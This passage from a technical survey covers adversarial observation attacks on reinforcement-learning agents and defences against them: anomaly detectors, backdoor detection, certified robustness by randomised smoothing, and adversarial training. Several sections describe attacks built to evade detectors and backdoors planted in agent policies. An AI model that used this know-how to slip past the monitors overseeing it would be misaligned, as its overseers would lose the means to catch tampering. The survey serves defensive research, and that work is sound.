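| Universal, same pattern for all frames | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Averaged gradients, new each episode | −20 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| Averaged gradients, fixed | −21 | −21 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight restored the full Pong score under FGSM but made almost no difference to the averaged-gradient attacks. Against the other two universal attacks, it turned a heavy loss into a roughly even game. In Freeway, it recovered most of the score at this budget, but at a budget of 0.05 the averaged-gradient attacks reduced the score to 1 and 0. The prediction network's resistance to perturbed frames therefore depends on the kind of perturbation, even among these attacks, which weren't designed to beat visual foresight.

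### Looking for unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues proposed the action distribution divergence detector (AD3). It counts the actions the agent takes and how often each one follows another, rather than using the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions at each step. In Pong, for example, an agent that moves its paddle up will often do so again at the next step, and an attack disrupts such patterns.

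AD3 learns the normal pattern from 12 episodes in a safe environment. The agent then plays another 24 safe episodes, which show how far the pattern varies from one episode to the next. AD3 measures this variation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) )

Suppose an agent that has just moved up normally moves up again 80 per cent of the time and chooses each of two other actions 10 per cent of the time. If an attack changes these frequencies to 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the divergence is about 0.33. AD3 sets its threshold at or near the highest divergence in the safe episodes. In use, it updates the frequencies at every step and raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for long enough.

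AD3 had perfect precision and recall in Pong against five attacks on each of three agents. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is the share of attacked episodes that set off an alarm. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of 15 cases, and recall fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 in the other three. Some of the attacks that AD3 missed changed only 20 to 30 per cent of the agent's actions, and the agent's return remained high.

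Breakout was harder because an attacked episode can end after as few as 112 steps. Early in an episode, the action frequencies are based on too few actions, which makes even a normal episode look unusual. For the DQN agent, precision was 0.7 under four of the attacks, so about three in ten alarms were false. Under the fifth attack, precision and recall were both 0.2.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Each comes from only ten episodes, and Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings separately for each game and agent to get the best results. AD3 is also slow to detect an attack. In Pong it skipped the first 400 steps and then checked for high divergence over a 200-step window. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so the alarm couldn't come until nearly 40 seconds into the game. A Pong agent can wait that long, but the robots in the adversarial patch experiments were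 often beyond recovery after two seconds.

The AD3 paper acknowledges that the method assumes a sustained attack, but argues that an attacker who perturbs fewer frames will also do less damage. This is true of attacks spaced at regular intervals but not of the timed attack, which the paper does not test AD3 against.

### How confidence changes around an observation

A third kind of detector needs neither a prediction network nor a record of past actions. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look at how the policy's loss changes when the observation changes slightly. If a\* is the agent's preferred action at the current observation s, the loss is

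J(s) = −ln π(a\*|s)

This is the negative logarithm of the largest action probability, so it is 0.11 when the agent's confidence is 0.9 and 0.69 when its confidence is 0.5. The detector does not apply a threshold to J itself. It measures the curvature of J, meaning how far J departs from a straight line near the observation:

1. Compute the gradient of J and take a small step η in the direction that lowers the agent's confidence, keeping a\* fixed.
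2. Use the gradient to predict J at the new point as if J were a straight line.
3. Subtract this prediction from the true value of J there.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is more than a set number of standard deviations from its average in clean play.

The result of the subtraction is

L(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s)·η ] ≈ ½ ηᵀHη

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. If the straight line predicts that J will rise from 0.11 to 0.21 but it rises only to 0.15, L is −0.06 and the curvature is negative. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that L was generally negative for clean observations and clearly higher for attacked ones.

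Their explanation starts with the attacker's search for a nearby observation at which the loss for some wrong action is low. Suppose the search minimises the sum of this loss and a penalty for distance from the original observation, and ends at a local minimum. The sum can't curve downwards there in any direction, because a further step would then lower it. If the penalty's curvature is at most c, the loss's curvature there must be at least −c. Training places no such limit on the loss's curvature at a clean observation, because it adjusts the network's weights and not the observation.

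The argument is exact only if the attack reaches a local minimum. FGSM usually doesn't, yet the detector worked best against it. In seven Atari games, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of clean observations, the detector caught at least 99.4 per cent of FGSM perturbations. It caught 71 to 99 per cent of those from one stronger attack and 69 to 94 per cent from another, both of which search for very small perturbations.

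Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also attacked their detector with full knowledge of how it worked. One attack cut the detection rate of an older classifier test to below 2 per cent, but their detector's rate stayed at 86 per cent or more. A second attack, tailored to their detector, was more successful. The table compares its detection rate with that of the standard attack it was based on, again with 1 per cent false alarms.

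| Game | Standard attack | Attack designed to evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| River Raid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |

The detector held up much better than most of the classifier detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, but it missed more than half of the perturbations in Alien and Seaquest. The attacks in the table also had to keep at least 90 per cent of their effect on the agent's performance. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that less detectable perturbations changed the agent's action less often, so an attacker who accepted a weaker attack could probably have lowered the detection rates further.

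### Detectors that don't use the action distribution

Other detectors work from the observations alone. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of observations. When the latest observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, a second network estimates the true observation and passes the estimate to the policy. They trained the second network by attacking recorded observations, so they didn't have to risk damaging a robot by running it under attack.

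The tests covered five simulated bodies, each controlled by two kinds of agent, under four attacks. The defence often recovered most of the lost return. A PPO agent controlling Hopper scored 247 under a learned adversary and 3,068 once the defence was added, compared with about 3,200 without an attack. The defence helped less in some other cases. A PPO agent controlling Ant scored −157 under an attack on its Q-values and 1,042 with the defence, far below its normal 5,500 or so.

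Xiong and colleagues then attacked the policy and both added networks at once. The largest further loss was 28 per cent of the defended return. In 23 of the 40 combinations of body, agent and attack, the agent did better against the attacker who knew about the defence than against the one who didn't, by as much as 63 per cent. An informed attacker can always fall back on the original attack, so a good adaptive attack should never do less damage. Chance may explain some of these results, but others suggest that the adaptive attacks were far from the strongest possible.

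In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues instead used the policy network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an action. These contain much more information than the action distribution, and the agent has to compute them anyway. The car in their simulation could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. Their attacks made it brake constantly, accelerate constantly or swerve between lanes.

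Eleven standard anomaly detectors were fitted to the activations from 500 moments of normal driving. With the largest perturbations tested, eight of the detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the worst had 0.90 or 0.91. This is far better than the results for entropy in CoinRun, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Repeatedly forcing the same action may also produce unusually distinctive activations, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection.

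No detector that relies on what the agent observes can be secure against every attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector with a 3 per cent false positive rate. It caught standard attacks almost every time, but rarely caught attacks constrained to look statistically normal.

### Planted backdoors

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses uncertainty to detect a different threat, the backdoor attack. Someone tampers with the agent before deployment so that it plays normally until it meets a trigger. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels or a particular series of movements by an opponent.

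PolicyGuard records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process to them. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which is small near the recorded data and grows further away. In the simplest case, with one noise-free recorded point and a common measure of similarity, the variance at distance d is

1 − exp(−d²)

This value is 0 at the recorded point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3, so a state and action unlike any in the clean episodes get a high uncertainty score. The model needs a whole episode to compute the score, so PolicyGuard completes the current episode with endings from recorded ones and averages the resulting scores.

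PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 for pixel triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers based on an opponent's movements in four two-player games. STRIP, a method from image classification that reads the policy's action probabilities, did slightly better on the pixel triggers, with 0.900. But when Guo and Huang put the malicious behaviour in a separate policy that took over when the trigger appeared, STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

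We can infer little about adversarial noise from these figures. An observation attack exploits weaknesses the policy already has, whereas a backdoor compromises the policy itself, and the attacker may have shaped the policy's confidence along with its actions. Guo and Huang did not test PolicyGuard against perturbations computed from the policy's gradients.

### False alarms

A classifier's false positive rate applies to each image, but an agent makes a decision at every step. If a detector wrongly raises an alarm on a fraction f of clean steps, an episode of N steps will contain on average

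N × f

false alarms. With the 1 per cent rate that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used, a clean episode of 1,000 steps would have about ten. An Atari agent plays that many steps in 67 seconds, so there would be a false alarm roughly every seven seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through the episode without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To keep that chance at 95 per cent, the detector could be wrong on only about 1 clean step in 20,000.

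The other detectors that judge each step have higher rates. PolicyGuard's comes from a test against a recent backdoor attack.

| Signal | False alarm rate per step | Expected false alarms in 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the loss | 1% | 10 |
| Reconstruction of observations | up to 5% | up to 50 |
| Internal activations | 10% | 100 |
| Gaussian process variance | about 10% | about 100 |

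Waiting for several alarms before reacting can help. Suppose the agent divides an episode into blocks of ten steps and reacts only if a block contains at least three alarms. If false alarms occurred independently on 1 per cent of clean steps, the agent would react by mistake about once in 88 clean episodes of 1,000 steps. If an attacker perturbed every step and the detector caught only 38 per cent of the perturbations, as in Seaquest, the agent would still react in 80 per cent of blocks.

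The independence assumption is optimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike and a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. The rule also gives up the main benefit of checking every step, since it responds late and would usually miss an attack on one or two decisive steps in a block. AD3 makes a similar trade-off in Pong, where it raises few false alarms but responds after a long delay.

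### What to do after an alarm

The agent still has to act after an alarm, and a suitable response depends on how often the alarm is false. Suppose that an attacker perturbs one step in 1,000, and a detector catches 85 per cent of these with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The share of alarms that are genuine is

(0.001 × 0.85) / (0.001 × 0.85 + 0.999 × 0.01)

or about 8 per cent. Stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if ignoring a real attack cost about 13 times as much as stopping.

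Replacing the suspect observation is a milder response. Visual foresight replaces it with the predicted frame, and Xiong and colleagues replace it with an estimate of the true observation. If the alarm is false, the agent still acts on something close to what it observed. Xiong and colleagues' agents kept 91 to 100 per cent of their normal return with false alarms on up to 5 per cent of clean steps. But the replacement must also be accurate during a real attack, and the Pong results for visual foresight show that it may not be.

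Tekgul and colleagues suggest that an agent should suspend an episode that could end badly, which doesn't require an accurate replacement for the attacked observation. When their DQN agent stopped after an AD3 alarm, it lost no games of Pong under any of the five attacks, at a budget of either 0.01 or 0.02. With visual foresight, it lost every game under the two averaged-gradient attacks. However, they counted suspended games as not lost, although the agent hadn't won them either.

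Stopping a vehicle can be dangerous. Pintor and colleagues ended the simulation at the first alarm, as if the car had pulled into an emergency lane, and the crash rate under attack fell sharply. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 10 per cent of clean observations. Their episodes last up to 40 steps, so if false alarms were independent, the detector would stop more than 98 per cent of full-length journeys without an attack. A threshold that gave fewer false alarms would probably still catch most of these attacks, since the detectors separated them from normal driving almost perfectly. But 1,000 clean test observations are too few to show whether the false-alarm rate could be low enough for everyday driving.

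Franzmeyer and colleagues scored detected attacks as complete failures for the attacker, while acknowledging that an agent may have no safe fallback. Even if it has one, triggering it may serve the attacker's purpose. One of the attacks on the simulated car was meant only to stop it. If the car stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, an attacker who does not mind being detected can achieve much the same result by setting off the alarm.

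## Can a margin between actions be turned into a guarantee?

An agent doesn't need to detect an attack that provably can't change its action. Researchers have proved such guarantees, called certificates, by comparing the gap between the values of an agent's actions with how much a perturbation could move those values. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including untried ones. The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which began as a defence for image classifiers.

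### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a small enough perturbation can't change this label. As Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, the perturbation can be as large as

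R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

R is the certified radius. p₁ is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the chance that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ is 0.1, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the radius is 0.128. The size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

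The theorem works because slightly altering an image leaves the distribution of its noisy copies almost the same, so the vote can't change much. The radius grows with the classifier's confidence, measured as the share of votes under noise. An attacker can't inflate this share the way PGD inflates a softmax probability. If the vote is too close, the classifier can abstain.

### Choosing the best worst case

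An agent has to act at every step. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) point out in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most certification methods for classifiers only flag an answer as sensitive to perturbations, which doesn't tell an agent what to do. Their method, CARRL, instead uses the bounds to choose the action.

If the attacker can change an observation by at most ε, the true state must be within ε of what the agent sees. CARRL considers the worst of these possible states for each action:

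Q_L(s, a) = min over s′ within ε of s of Q(s′, a)

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q_L. Suppose a robot sees an obstacle slightly to its left. At the observed position, driving straight on has a Q-value of 0.9 and going round has 0.7. Across all the positions where the obstacle could really be, driving straight on ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 and going round from 0.6 to 0.75. An ordinary DQN agent drives straight on, but CARRL goes round because its lowest value is 0.6 rather than 0.2. The action gap of 0.2 at the observed position doesn't measure how quickly the values change nearby.

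The same bounds give a certificate. The chosen action's Q-value in the true state can fall short of the best available by at most

maxₐ Q_U(s, a) − Q_L(s, chosen action)

where Q_U is the highest value an action could have. For the robot, this is 1.0 − 0.6, or 0.4. The same formula would give a weaker guarantee of 0.8 for driving straight on.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for most networks, so CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on it. It passes the range of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. When a unit's input could be positive or negative, CARRL replaces the unit with two straight lines that enclose all its possible outputs. Larger perturbations create more of these units and move the lines further apart, which makes the bound looser.

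Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on Cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for each step it stays up, to a maximum of 200. A perturbation of 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105. CARRL scored 200 under the same perturbation when set to allow for perturbations of up to 0.1. It took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary agent. The attack was designed against the ordinary agent, so CARRL could score lower under an attack tailored to it, though the certificate would still hold.

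Allowing for too much uncertainty makes the agent overcautious. In a task where it had to reach a goal while avoiding another moving agent, its reward dropped sharply once it allowed for position errors of more than about 0.2. At 2.0 it ran away and never reached the goal. This is partly because the bounds are loose, and partly because cautious behaviour takes the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where its Q-values may be wrong.

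CARRL's certificate bounds the network's estimates of those Q-values, so it depends on the theory's assumption that training has found the true values. Even the true Q-values give the expected return only if play is normal after the current step, and an attacker who perturbs every observation will prevent that.

The method is also limited when the input is an image. For Pong, Everett and colleagues tested an attacker who could only move the ball in the image down by up to seven pixels. CARRL ran the network once for each place the ball might really have been. This recovered much of the lost score, but it does not protect the agent from arbitrary noise.

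### Smoothing the Q-values

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied randomised smoothing to DQN agents, including ones that play from images. Their smoothed agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation:

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s + Δ, a) ], where Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

It takes the action with the highest average, a₁. If a₂ is the runner-up and all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, the certified radius is

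r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹( (Q̃(s, a₁) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) ) − Φ⁻¹( (Q̃(s, a₂) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) ) ]

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian smoothing limits how much a perturbation can change a value. If we rescale a smoothed value to between 0 and 1, apply Φ⁻¹ and multiply by σ, the result can't change by more than the size of the perturbation. The gap between the results for the two highest-valued actions can therefore shrink by at most twice that size. The action can change only if this gap closes, so the perturbation must be at least r, which is half the original gap.

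Wu, Li and colleagues name two obstacles that classifiers don't face. A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but Q-values have no known range. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the top two smoothed values are 0.7 and 0.5. If the range is 0 to 1, the radius is

0.05 × [ Φ⁻¹(0.7) − Φ⁻¹(0.5) ] = 0.05 × 0.524 ≈ 0.026

If the range is −1 to 2, the rescaled values are 0.567 and 0.5, and the radius falls to about 0.008. That is less than a third of the earlier radius, although the agent's preference is the same.

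They estimate the range by running the agent and recording its Q-values, then clip any later value that falls outside it. Clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimate is poor. But one rare state with a very low Q-value would widen the range and so shrink the radius everywhere else. Dividing every reward by ten also divides the range by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, whereas the preference measure that Lin and colleagues used to time their attack changes with the scale of the rewards.

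The other obstacle is that Q-values are not probabilities. A smoothed classifier can count votes and use the standard margins of error for proportions. For averages of Q-values, Wu, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error of

(V_max − V_min) · √( ln(1/α) / 2m )

for m noisy copies and an error rate of α. With their settings of 10,000 copies and 5 per cent, this is 1.2 per cent of the range. The method subtracts it from the winner's value and adds it to the runner-up's, which lowers the two radii in the example to about 0.023 and 0.005. If the top two values are within 2.4 per cent of the range of each other, it can't certify the action at all.

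Mu and colleagues avoid both obstacles by counting how often each action wins, as in a classifier's vote. Suppose an agent's top two Q-values are 0.51 and 0.50 in each of 10,000 noisy copies. With σ at 0.1 and Q-values ranging from 0 to 1, the formula based on Q-values gives a radius of only about 0.001, even without a margin of error. Counting would certify a radius of around 0.3, because the same action wins every vote. Counting can therefore give a far stronger guarantee when one action wins consistently but by a small margin.

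### What the radius reveals in Pong

In Pong, the certified radius rises and falls with the ball. Wu, Li and colleagues describe four stages, illustrated by two consecutive points from one game:

1. The ball starts off towards the opponent, and the radius is small.
2. The opponent returns the ball, and the radius grows gradually.
3. The ball approaches the agent's paddle, and the radius grows quickly.
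4. The opponent misses, the ball disappears and the radius collapses.

All the agents they tested on Pong showed a similar cycle. This is encouraging for a defender, because the agent's choice is hardest to change when a wrong move would lose a point. It also supports Lin and colleagues' assumption that agents have strong preferences in critical states. However, Pong may be unusually favourable. Grushin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between preference and stakes in that game.

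A large radius also doesn't show that an action is good. If a policy ignores its observations and always takes the same action, no perturbation can change its behaviour. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, three agents trained to resist small perturbations still played well when σ was as high as 4.0. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so a single noisy copy would have looked like static. Averaging 10,000 copies recovers some of the picture, but the agents may also have needed little information, since moving forwards is usually the right choice.

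These three agents had by far the largest radii, about 1.6 for one and more than 2.0 for the other two. Raising σ mostly made agents trained in the ordinary way play worse without increasing the radius. In Pong, nearly all agents needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. More noise makes the smoothed values change more slowly but also brings the top two values closer together.

With 10,000 copies, averaging took between 2 and 9 seconds per step, so the smoothed agent was at least 30 times too slow to play an Atari game in real time.

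### Attackers who react to earlier steps

A certificate for single actions leaves open how much reward the agent will collect over a whole episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total directly. Their agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation once and acts on the result, so it needs no averaging and runs at almost normal speed. The attacker has a single budget, B, for the whole episode:

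√( ‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B

where ‖εₜ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation at step t. The attacker can spread the budget evenly or spend it all on one critical step.

The classifier proof can't be applied to an episode by treating all its observations as one long input, because an attacker can adapt to the noise during the episode. The proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one centred on the clean input and one on the perturbed input. The shapes would match if the attacker fixed every perturbation in advance. But an attacker can watch the agent's first action and infer something about the noise the agent added. Suppose the attacker then pushes the second observation up if the first noise was positive and down if it was negative. The noise at the two steps is independent, but the first noise now predicts the second observation, so the attacked distribution has a different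 shape from the clean one.

Wu, Li and colleagues also give bounds on the return by smoothing the whole episode at once, but acknowledge that these don't apply to an adaptive attacker, meaning one that knows about the defence and also reacts to earlier steps of the episode.

Kumar and colleagues repaired the argument by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart. In smoothing, the lemma identifies the worst case for an agent that succeeds with probability p when there is no attack, which is that its successes are exactly the outcomes the attack makes relatively least likely. For two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, those outcomes lie on one side of a flat boundary, so their probability is easy to compute. When the attacker reacts to earlier steps, the boundary can be very complicated.

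Their adaptive version of the lemma shows that the complicated case is no worse than a simple one:

1. For any attacker who acts at random, there is a deterministic one who does at least as much damage.
2. Letting this attacker spend any leftover budget at the last step can only lower the worst-case chance of success.
3. Merging the last two perturbations into a single one at the earlier step, with the same total size, leaves the worst case unchanged. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the size of a perturbation matters.
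4. Repeating this merges the whole budget into one number in the first observation.

The problem is then to compare two ordinary bell curves a distance B apart. If the agent succeeds with probability p under its own noise, its chance of success under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. The table gives the guaranteed chance of success for two agents, in per cent.

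| Attack budget | Agent that succeeds 99% of the time | Agent that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 97 | 78 |
| σ | 91 | 61 |
| 2σ | 63 | 24 |
| 3σ | 25 | 4 |

Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game in which an attack reduces the chance of success to exactly this bound. Improving the formula therefore requires an assumption about the game or the policy. In a particular game, the strongest attack may still involve waiting for a critical state.

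"Success" can mean any outcome, such as a return above some threshold. In Cartpole, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, so the average return is the sum, over the 200 steps, of the chance that the pole is still up at each step. If the pole stays up for all 200 steps in 99 per cent of noisy episodes, the average return under attack is at least 181 with a budget of σ and at least 125 with a budget of 2σ.

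In their experiments, the agents used noise both in training and when acting, and 10,000 episodes per setting gave bounds with 95 per cent confidence. At some attack budgets in Cartpole, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return against any attacker was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. That attack used its budget only on steps where the forced action had a much lower Q-value than the agent's choice, so it was a fair test of an undefended agent.

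The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong, in which the winner is the first to 21 points. Suppose an attacker needs a budget of 0.5σ to disrupt one point. Disrupting 21 points takes √21 times as much, or about 2.3σ. If the agent reaches an outcome 99 per cent of the time without an attack, it is guaranteed to reach it at least 97 per cent of the time under the smaller budget, but only 51 per cent under the larger one. The formula is pessimistic for Pong because it also covers games in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, while each point in Pong is almost a fresh start.

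Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which did considerably better than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was weak. The agent draws new noise at each step, so an attack that would succeed on average may fail on a particular draw.

### Guarantees per step and per episode

If every action in an episode has a certified radius larger than the attacker's budget, and the environment isn't random, the attacker can't change the return. But this guarantee no longer holds if even one step is uncertified. Certifying 99 per cent of the actions in a 500-step episode leaves five uncertified, and at any of those steps the attacker could send the agent into states that nobody has checked.

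Wu, Li and colleagues deal with this by search. Their algorithm follows every action the attacker could force at each uncertified step and reports the lowest return it finds. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are about a million paths. They limited the search to 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in Cartpole, and some runs took four or five days. One of the perturbation-resistant Freeway agents was guaranteed at least 2 points when every observation could change by an ℓ2 distance of 1.2. In Pong, the search could guarantee a return above zero only for small perturbations.

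The statistical confidence also falls as the number of states in which the attacker can change the action grows. Each certificate in the search has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so with N such states the guaranteed confidence in the whole result is 0.95ᴺ, which drops below one half at N = 14. Mu and colleagues certify teams of agents, which makes the problem harder because they have to run a test for each agent at every step. They correct for the number of tests and give more weight to the agents whose actions matter most to the team's reward.

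| Method | What it guarantees | Attacker's budget | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | The chosen action's estimated Q-value is close to the best | Per observation | Loose bounds, small networks |
| CROP, single actions | The action doesn't change | Per observation | The action may be a bad one |
| CROP, search | A minimum return from one starting state | Per observation | Time grows exponentially |
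| Policy smoothing | A minimum average return | Whole episode | Weak in long games |

None of these methods lets the agent abstain. CROP takes the action with the highest smoothed value even when it can't certify that action, and Mu and colleagues record a radius of 0 when their test fails. A person or a backup controller could take over at these steps, but in Pong that would mostly happen when the ball is far away and help is least needed. Policy smoothing doesn't need to identify weak steps, because it allows some actions to change as long as the total return stays high enough.

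### Certificates for cautious agents

More recent work has extended guarantees on the return to other objectives. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September, certify agents that care about bad outcomes as well as the average. For a return G, their objective is

(1/β) · ln E[ exp(βG) ]

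where a negative β penalises variation. Suppose that one policy earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other, and another policy always earns 0.88. The first has the better average, 0.90. With β at −0.6 its score is only 0.87, so the steady policy wins.

Li and colleagues build on ReCePS, a 2024 method that bounds how different an attacked episode can be from a clean one and finds the worst average return within that limit. They trained policies with different values of β and compared the policies' certified bounds in Cartpole, the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and a problem of deciding when to repair a machine. Cautious training generally raised the bounds, even when performance was measured by the plain average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

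The machine problem suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so it's more likely to make the same decision when the reported wear is slightly wrong. An agent that is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs. CARRL's agent also performed better with some caution but worse with too much, although its caution came from how it chose actions, not from training.

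Two features of the study limit what the bounds show. Its derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for their bound, spreading the budget over later steps makes the worst case no worse. The same may well be true here, but Li and colleagues assume it instead of proving it for their setting. The budgets are also large for the amount of noise. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budget went up to 1. Their formula for ℓ1 perturbations allows a difference between clean and attacked episodes of

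2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

which reaches 0.95 at a budget of only 0.2, on a scale where 1 means no overlap at all. Beyond that point, little of the agent's clean performance can count towards the bound.

### Certified sizes and real attacks

Most attacks on Atari agents limit the change to each pixel, whereas these certificates mostly limit the ℓ2 size of the whole perturbation. Changing n pixels by ε each gives an ℓ2 size of ε√n. The table converts some per-pixel budgets to ℓ2 sizes for an agent that sees four frames at a time, or 28,224 pixel values. The sizes would be half as large for an agent that sees one frame.

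| Perturbation | Change per pixel | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' attack on Pong | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| One brightness step | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| Tekgul and colleagues' universal attack | 0.01 | 1.68 |

The largest radii for Freeway, at more than 2.0, would cover all of these. In Pong, with σ at 0.03 and 10,000 noisy copies, CROP's formula can't give a radius above 0.07, even if the best action's Q-value is at the top of the range and the runner-up's is at the bottom. Real Q-values are much closer together, so most radii must be far smaller. These radii are too small to guarantee safety against Huang and colleagues' attack, and they would cover the tiny perturbations used by Sun and colleagues only in states with a very large gap between actions.

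Policy smoothing has to cover the whole episode. A single point in Pong lasts about 100 steps, each with a new frame of 7,056 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.001 uses a total budget of 0.84. For the noise level σ to be at least as large as this budget, the agent would have to play with noise of at least 0.84 on pixels that run from 0 to 1. Training with noise helps an agent tolerate more of it, but the agents tested with CROP in Pong mostly needed noise of 0.03 or less.

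Attacks that change a few pixels a lot are further outside the guarantee. When Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack uses its whole budget on 28 pixels, its ℓ2 size is √28, or about 5.3, more than twice the radius of 2.0 reported for Freeway. The adversarial patches and tablecloths used against robots alter many more than 28 pixels.

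## Can a policy be trained so that noise does not change its choices?

A certificate measures how much noise a trained policy can withstand, and for most agents tested so far that amount is very small. Researchers first tried to raise it with adversarial training, the main defence that has held up for classifiers, but this mostly failed when they applied it directly to agents.

### Adversarial training without labels

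Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents while attacking their observations. In Hopper, an ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack, one trained with attacks on half its steps scored 174, and one trained with attacks on every step scored 6. DQN agents did slightly better. Training with attacks on half the frames lowered a Pong agent's clean score from 21 to 10, and a PGD attack still made it lose every point.

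An attack on an agent during training changes its action, so the agent spends much of its training in situations caused by its own mistakes. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because an attack changes neither the correct label nor the next image. If the attack on an agent is too strong, the agent may never solve the task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that it then loses the reward signal it needs to improve.

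The attack in the PPO experiment may also have been a poor choice. It searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, isn't necessarily the one that leads to the worst action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports a later test of the same approach, in which a Hopper agent still scored 2,755 when it wasn't attacked. But the strongest attack cut its score to 291 and an ordinary agent's to 636. Adversarial training of this kind doesn't always ruin an agent's performance, but it gave little protection in either study.

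### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues call their model of observation attacks a state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP the set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent in state s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value W of a state satisfies

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) ]

where ŝ is the false observation and R is the reward. In a small problem, applying this formula repeatedly to any starting guess gives the exact worst-case value.

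Finding the best policy is harder because one may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this in an example with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can report any state as any other. The table shows the expected return from each starting state.

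| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best ordinary policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
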